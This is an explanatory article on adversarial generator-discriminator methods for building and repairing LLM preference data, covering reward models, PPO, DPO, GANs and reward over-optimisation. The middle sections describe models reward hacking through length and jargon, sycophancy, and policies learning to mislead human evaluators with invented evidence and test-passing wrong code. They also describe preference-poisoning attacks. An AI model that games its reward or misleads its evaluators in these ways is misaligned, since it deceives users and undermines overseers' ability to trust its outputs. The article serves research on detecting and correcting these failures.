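# Adversarial generator-discriminator methods for building and hardening LLM preference data

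## Preference data, reward models and the generator-discriminator game

Adversarial generator-discriminator methods create and repair the data that teach a language model which of two answers is better. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and therefore to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on example answers written by people or a stronger model, and then usually train it on human comparisons between answers. The adversarial methods belong to this last stage. One model, the generator, writes answers or prompts, and another, the discriminator, scores or classifies them. Developers train the two against each other. Researchers introduced this approach in 2014 for images, and it was hard to adapt to text.

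### From one comparison to a loss

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline, and includes a draft. The other recommends using being busy as an excuse and adds that "Professors have to deal with it." A labeller prefers the polite answer. The prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser) form a preference pair.

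The label records which answer won and nothing about the margin. To get a number out of it, developers train a reward model $r(x, y)$, which gives any single answer a score, and they assume that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the verdict. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The formula follows from a simple picture of the labeller, who perceives each answer's true reward plus some random noise and picks the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the logistic function $\sigma$ comes out exactly. Training then makes the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs,

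$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model gives both answers to the student the same score, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the polite answer scores two points higher, and rises to about 2.13 if the rude one does. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it.

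Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a closely related loss. Their labellers picked the best of four answers, because reading the prompt takes most of the effort and four options get more out of each reading. The researchers also measured how noisy these judgments are. On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

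The Bradley-Terry model can account for noise in preference labels, but not for cycles. Zeng and colleagues construct three labellers who are each perfectly consistent but who collectively prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each by two votes to one. No single score per answer can reproduce these preferences, so a reward model fitted to labels from people with different preferences may be wrong even with unlimited data.

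### Training the policy

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over answers. The usual objective asks for high reward without much movement away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

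The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. In practice, training subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ from each answer's reward, so an answer that training has made ten times more likely loses about $2.3\beta$ points. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for this penalty: it keeps the policy's answers varied; it preserved coherence and topic in their style tasks, where labellers judged only style; and it keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Far from that text, the reward model's scores are unreliable, and the policy can raise them without writing better answers, which is called reward hacking.

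Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pursues this objective by reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an additional network estimates the expected reward at each token. The update raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It stops pushing a token's probability further in that direction once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. A later variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the additional network and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

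Rejection sampling is cruder. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answer as if an expert had written it. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the loss as $-\log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{best}} \mid x)$ and lists best-of-N and RAFT as other names for the procedure.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution,

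$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But rearranging for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives each answer an implicit reward, $r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on these implicit rewards:

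$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL term survives implicitly in the reference model. But DPO no longer samples from the policy, so it gets no information about answers outside the dataset. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the danger with three possible answers. The reference model produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third. The only preference data rank answer 1 above answer 2. The exact solution of the original objective can never assign probability to answer 3, but the DPO loss is just as low if the policy drops answer 2 and shifts most of its probability to answer 3, which no labeller has judged.

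Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Direct Preference Optimization* claims performance similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning, but leaves open how DPO behaves outside the training distribution. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a comparison on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model in 42% of cases and the DPO model in 30%, and the rest were ties. This comparison covers only one dataset and one machine judge. The three-answer example is a better reason for care because it holds regardless of how well the training is tuned. It suggests that the data should include fresh answers from the policy itself.

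### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a way to train a model against its own fresh output. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a sample, for instance a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Both networks train on one quantity, which $D$ raises and $G$ lowers:

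$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The original analogy compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each improves under pressure from the other until the fake notes pass for real ones. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone, because each side's loss depends on parameters that only the other controls.

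For a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / \big(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)\big)$. It assigns 3/4 to a sample that is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output. With this discriminator, the objective becomes $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that equals zero only when the two distributions match. The generator therefore does best by matching the data distribution exactly, in which case the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere.

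The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before every generator update. Real training alternates a few discriminator steps with one generator step, and it has two typical failures. Early on, the discriminator rejects every generated sample with near certainty, so the second term flattens out and the generator receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this by having the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. Later, a generator that trains too long against a stale discriminator can collapse and produce the same few samples repeatedly. A policy trained against a frozen reward model runs much the same risk, and according to *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the KL penalty keeps it from collapsing into repeating its single highest-scoring answer.

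Noise-contrastive estimation, which predates GANs, teaches a model to separate real data from a fixed noise distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014 that its learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a small part of the data. A preference dataset plausibly has a similar problem if its rejected answers stay the same while the policy improves.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, blamed much of the instability on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line in the plane and the generator's samples lie on a parallel line at distance $\theta$. The divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ other than zero, so it gives no hint that a smaller $\theta$ would be better. The Wasserstein or earth-mover distance, the least work needed to carry one pile of probability onto the other, is $|\theta|$ and falls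 steadily as the lines approach. It also has a form that a network can estimate:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\big[f(x)\big].$$

The function $f$ replaces the discriminator. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) keeps the name "critic" for it because it gives real samples higher scores than generated ones instead of classifying them. The condition $\|f\|_L \le 1$, a Lipschitz limit, stops its output from changing faster than its input. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced a version of this limit by clipping every weight to a small interval, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Even so, developers could train the critic close to its optimum and still get useful gradients for the generator, and collapse became rarer in the group's image experiments.

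A reward model is much like a Wasserstein critic, since both output an unbounded score and learn from score differences. But ordinary reward models do not satisfy a Lipschitz condition, so the Wasserstein guarantees do not carry over. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* acknowledges that this condition is missing from its own game between a policy and a reward model.

### Imitating an expert

Preference training teaches a model how to respond to a prompt, so it is closer to imitation learning than to drawing digits. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as an agent acquiring a policy from a record of what an expert agent did. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning from situations to the expert's actions. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is the same procedure. The known weakness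 of behavioural cloning is that a small mistake takes the learner into a situation the expert never faced, where another mistake is more likely.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced cloning with a game in which the "real" samples are the expert's actions $a$ in states $s$:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s, a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s, a)\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

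Here $\pi_E$ is the expert, and the entropy term $H(\pi)$ rewards varied behaviour. The labels are the reverse of the 2014 convention, so $D$ is close to 1 for the learner's actions and close to 0 for the expert's. In each round, the learner acts, the discriminator takes a gradient step to better distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's, and the learner takes a small reinforcement-learning step to reduce the cost $\log D(s, a)$.

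On nine simulated control tasks, the method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed less data than the method on one task, an arm-control problem called Reacher. Ho and Ermon needed about as much interaction with the simulator to train the method as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

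Those are physics simulations, and the case for adversarial imitation is less clear in text. A language model's state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each new token changes it in a perfectly predictable way. Zeng and colleagues cite a result that cloning keeps its guarantees over long sequences in this setting if its loss is minimised exactly, which nobody can do for a neural network. They also cite an older analysis in which cloning's errors grow with the square of the sequence length. Imitation is also limited by its goal of matching the expert, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that an imitator is not generally meant to do better.

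### Why text complicates the game

Changing a pixel slightly changes the discriminator's output slightly, so gradients can pass back through an image to the generator's weights. They can't pass through text in the same way, because the generator must pick a definite token at each position and there is no token one per cent of the way from "sorry" to "busy". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) identified this problem and another, that a discriminator can judge only a complete sequence, which leaves unclear how much credit each word deserves.

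They avoided this problem by treating the generator as a reinforcement-learning policy and the discriminator's score for the finished text as its reward. To estimate the reward for a word in an unfinished text, they used Monte Carlo search, which completes the text in several ways and scores the completions. *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation* (2018) describes the same idea for text that responds to an input. The state is the input plus the words so far, and the action is the next word. Training raises the probability of words that lead to higher expected scores, without needing to pass a gradient through the discriminator. The approach is still in use. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator's reward for resembling human demonstrations with an automatic check that the answer is correct.

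Reinforcement learning still has the stale-discriminator problem. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that if the discriminator gets one update for every policy update, it lags behind, and its reward becomes noisy and easy to exploit. The paper's remedies are to give the discriminator extra updates, keep old samples from both sides in its training batches, and cap the size of the reward.

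Paired losses avoid the break in another way. They treat the expert's answer to each prompt as chosen and the policy's own answer as rejected, so the discriminator can train on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With the DPO substitution, even the policy's update needs no reinforcement learning, because once the answers are written down, the gradient can flow through their probabilities, which are smooth functions of the policy's weights. Zeng and colleagues consider the automatic labels reasonable as long as the expert data are of high quality. The labels become less reliable as the policy improves, because an answer as good as the expert's is still labelled rejected.

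A game of either sort can supply four different things to a preference dataset.

| What the game supplies | The generator's part | The discriminator's part | What changes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers | Writes answers to existing prompts | Separates them from better answers | The losing side of each pair |
| Chosen-versus-rejected labels | Writes candidate answers | Decides which one is better | The mark on each pair |
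| Prompts | Writes new prompts | Scores the policy's answers to them | The questions that the pairs cover |
| A filter | Writes exploitative or flawed examples | Flags answers or pairs that resemble them | Which pairs remain in the training set |

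## How a policy games a fixed set of human preferences

A preference dataset records people's judgements of answers that an earlier version of the model usually wrote. The dataset stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can earn a higher reward in several ways without writing better answers. It can move towards answers unlike any the labellers saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable (distribution shift). It can add a surface feature, such as greater length, that preferred answers in the data tended to have (a label shortcut). Or it can write answers that look right to the labellers but are wrong, in which case the labels are mistaken. A single training run can involve all of these, and collecting more preference pairs fixes only some of them.

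### Distribution shift

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that looks accurate but fails. For one prompt, a model writes answer A 49% of the time, B 49% of the time and C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst answer has the highest reward.

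Ordinary test data would barely reveal this. If labellers compare pairs of different answers drawn from this model, about 92% of the pairs will be A against B, and the reward model ranks all of those correctly. The arithmetic below shows what happens if developers then use best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers.

| Answers drawn | Share of prompts answered with C | Average reward | Average true quality |
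|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, the reward model is mostly useful because it rejects B. With a hundred, C is almost always among the draws, and it gets the highest reward whenever it appears. The average reward rises with the number of draws, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong.

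Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, frame the general problem statistically, as estimating a reward and then optimising the estimate. Write $u(x, y)$ for the true quality of an answer, $\hat r(x, y)$ for the reward model's score, and $e = \hat r - u$ for the amount by which the score is too high. Training the reward model makes $e$ small on average over the dataset, but the policy moves towards answers with a large $u + e$, which selects for over-scoring as well as for quality. Even if the errors average zero over all possible answers, they will tend to be positive for the answers the policy favours. Accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence of how far the chosen answer falls short of the best available one, which is the quantity that matters.

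Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the mildest version. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, an answer that scores $s$ points above average is better than average by an expected

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variances, half of any gain in reward is a gain in quality and the other half is noise, so quality never falls as the reward rises. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for instance if they grow as the policy moves away from the data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy can lengthen its answers well past the point where that helps.

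The KL penalty limits the policy's drift from the training data, but that drift also undermines the usual tests of the reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model that is accurate on the old policy's answers may not be accurate on the new policy's.

### Shortcuts in the labels

Preference data can contain a shortcut from the start. Suppose labellers prefer informative answers, and informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model that treats length as a sign of quality will then predict the labels well, even though the labellers didn't judge by length. The policy can raise its reward by adding words without adding information, which breaks the correlation between length and informativeness that the reward model relied on.

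*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) attributes such shortcuts to compression. Labellers weigh truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, but training reduces all of this to one number. That number best preserves features that are easy to measure, such as verbosity and deferential formatting. These are also easier to produce than better reasoning, so optimisation tends to find them early. This hypothesis offers a common explanation for known failures but doesn't predict which feature a given dataset will over-reward.

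*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tried correcting for a known shortcut, length, in DPO-type methods. The correction changed how much win rate the policy gained for a given KL divergence, but it did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones. One plausible explanation for the correction's failure is that a policy that can no longer exploit length exploits some other feature instead.

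*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a severe case in a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from -0.35 to -0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% (42 correct answers to 28). That would be weak evidence alone, but accuracy also fell by 43 percentage points on 320 examples compared before and after training, with 141 going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A "Confidence Theater Score", which measures how lawyerly an answer looks, rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

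A model can take shortcuts without any change to its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case of automated prompt tuning in which a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to mimic the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

Agreement with the user is a harder case than length. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against models of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) cites the same analysis to explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear,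 so the two accounts are not independent. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, though the withdrawal doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

A reward model may favour agreement because the agreeable answers labellers saw also happened to be good more often. Agreement is then a shortcut, like length, and better-chosen pairs would expose it. But people may also like being agreed with. In that case the reward model has learned their preferences correctly, and the error is in the labels.

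### Misled labellers

A reward model that predicted every label perfectly would still reward a wrong answer that fooled the labellers. Gao and colleagues mention an early example in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball, because the people giving feedback judged it by what they could see.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback makes language models more misleading in this way. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, another model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every unit test, with an average of about 34 tests per problem. The researchers fine-tuned both 7-billion-parameter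 models on example answers, then trained them with PPO.

The experiment used three training rewards. For the question task, one reward model imitated human verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and another was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The programming task had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, the researchers instead gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. But it was not a model of human preferences, so the programming result is only indirect evidence about preference data.

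The researchers then recruited 35 people from Upwork for the question task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had been through PPO. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and correct verdicts earned more money. Correctness barely improved after PPO, but the evaluators' verdicts changed considerably:

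| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluation error, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

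An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. On the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and made its wrong arguments more consistent. On the programming task, its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the tests evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before PPO, so they hadn't simply stopped trying.

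Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings, because the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. One corrected experiment doesn't refute the other two, but it is a good reason not to use the original percentages to estimate how much normal preference training misleads people. The case for taking misled labellers seriously rests more on the training objective, which rewards whatever labellers approve, including wrong answers they can't tell from right ones.

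Gaming is different from poisoning, in which an outsider changes the data before training to steer the result, although both can leave developers with a bad policy. When a policy games preferences, the labellers have given their honest opinions and nobody has tampered with the dataset, but optimisation finds the weak points. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes poisoning attacks that flip the labels on existing pairs from those that add new pairs. The attacker in the paper tries to reach a target policy with as few flips as possible. Developers can defend against poisoning by tracing where their data came from, or by using a loss that tolerates some flipped labels. Neither measure does much about gaming, because it can happen with authentic data.

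### The over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the optimisation did harm. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the trusted score, called the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held back 10% for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, then optimised policies against these smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

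With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward in best-of-n sampling followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that rate. Both varied smoothly with the size of the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions against new data up to n = 60,000.

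In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks where $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4. The gain there is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 147 answers per prompt. The gain falls to zero at $d = 4$, a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers. The curve is quite flat around its peak when plotted against n, since six answers give about three quarters of the maximum gain and the gain doesn't fall back to that level until about 22,000.

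Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* is consistent with this, since its early drop to 33% accuracy came at a KL divergence of only about 0.007.

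In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an explicit KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold reward levelled off sooner, but the policy got no more gold reward at a given KL divergence than it did without the penalty. They cautioned that this could depend on the training settings. Larger policies started out better and had less to gain, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of smaller ones.

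DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet the reinforcement-learning formula also fits it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic fit. So the problem comes from optimising hard against a fixed set of comparisons, whether or not developers first train a separate reward model on them.

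Later work has found that the true reward need not rise and then fall as optimisation strengthens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain regularity conditions and with a bounded true reward, the true reward has at most one turning point. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple case without a decline, in which the reward has the same error for every answer. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-n sampling works as well as it would with the true reward. An error does harm when it is larger for the answers that optimisation favours.

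Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed something the 2022 study had left unclear, which is how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, every answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can achieve an expected gain above

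$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the labels carry no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the achievable gain by only about 41%, if the KL budget grows to match. A larger KL budget than the data support does not raise the bound and risks over-optimisation.

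The experiments are consistent with this slow growth. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns. The result held when random noise changed about a third of the labels, with fits of about 95% to 96%. But the experiments used no human labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

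### What more preference pairs can fix

More pairs help most with distribution shift, provided that they cover the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the value of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model as the policy moves. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

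$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Four rounds add about $1.39\,\beta d$ to the gold reward and sixteen rounds add about $2.77\,\beta d$, so the benefit grows slowly. The additional rounds don't change $\alpha$ or the ordinary noise it reflects. These results come from a derivation, not an experiment, and assume that the coefficients stay constant from round to round and that the distances add.

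Which pairs developers collect probably matters more than how many. The bound by Aouad and colleagues applies when developers choose pairs without any knowledge of the rewards. A generator-discriminator method instead finds the answers that currently score well and puts them into the next comparison. In the example with answers A, B and C, thousands of random pairs would mostly confirm again that A beats B, while a few comparisons between A and C would correct the mistake that matters. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, so their result doesn't show whether adversarial methods have an advantage.

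Similarly, if long answers won because they were informative, a reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut, and more pairs of the same kind will preserve the correlation. The reward model needs pairs that break it, such as a long, empty answer that loses to a short, informative one. A policy that is already exploiting the shortcut will write plenty of long, empty answers, and a discriminator that trains on them as rejected answers can stop rewarding them. Developers can also search for answers that a reward model wrongly scores high. Wang and colleagues warn that the evaluator and the policy can adapt to each other during this process and settle on shared blind spots. The discriminator's loss may then look normal even though both models miss the same error.

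Another option is to penalise answers whose estimated reward is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe a policy that optimises $\hat r(x, y) - \lambda s(x, y)$, where $s$ is large for answers on which the reward estimate is unreliable and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves for a simple linear setting that a cautious score of this kind beats ordinary best-of-n sampling by a margin that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$. The penalty addresses distribution shift without new labels, but it offers little protection against an error that runs throughout the data, because the estimated uncertainty is low for such errors.

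Collecting more pairs doesn't fix the errors of misled labellers. The Bradley-Terry model allows for random mistakes, which average out as the dataset grows because labellers still pick the better answer more than half the time. But a persuasive wrong answer can push that rate below half. Suppose labellers prefer such an answer to a correct one 65% of the time. The correct answer might come out ahead by luck in a handful of labels, but with ten thousand, the reward model will score the wrong answer about $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$ points higher, and adding more labels will only make that estimate more precise.

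A discriminator that learns from the same labellers under the same conditions inherits this error, even if it trains on the policy's newest answers. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this either, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. The labels must draw on something the original labellers lacked, such as more time, a reliable test of correctness or an expert's own answer. Wen and colleagues reported that a model trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled their evaluators far less often, although the doubts about their code also apply to that comparison. When an expert's answer is the chosen one, the label depends on who wrote it rather than on how convincing a hurried reader found it.

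## A reward model trained to tell expert answers from the policy's own

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO) labels new preference pairs automatically, so developers don't have to pay people to compare the policy's newest answers with better ones every time the policy changes. Pengyu Cheng, Yifan Yang and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and published it in the Findings of ACL 2024. They collect one expert answer for each prompt in a set, then label every answer the policy writes to those prompts as worse than the expert's, without checking whether it is. The reward model acts as the discriminator and is retrained in each round on pairs that include the policy's latest answers.

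### The objective and its two constraints

The policy and the reward model train on one quantity, which the policy raises and the reward model lowers:

$$\min_{r_\phi}\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim P_{\text{gold}}}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) < \eta_1, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \succ \tilde y \mid x) \,\|\, Q_\phi(y \succ \tilde y \mid x)\big) < \eta_2.$$

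The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second is the average score of the expert's answers, which are drawn from $P_{\text{gold}}$. The policy affects only the first term, while the reward model affects both and does best by scoring the expert's answers as far above the policy's as possible.

The first constraint is the usual limit on how far the policy moves from its reference model. The second applies to the reward model. $P(y \succ \tilde y \mid x)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to $\tilde y$, and $Q_\phi$ is the reward model's Bradley-Terry estimate of it. Without the second constraint, the reward model could improve its side of the objective forever by raising the scores of anything that looks like the expert's work.

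In practice, the second constraint becomes an ordinary loss. The divergence equals $-H(P) - \mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_\phi]$. The entropy $H(P)$ doesn't depend on the reward model, and the other term is the Bradley-Terry loss on human preference pairs. Cheng and colleagues also use the Bradley-Terry loss for the expert-versus-policy pairs, in place of the raw difference in scores, because it makes training more stable. The reward model therefore minimises

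$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\text{expert over policy}) + \beta_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\text{human pairs}).$$

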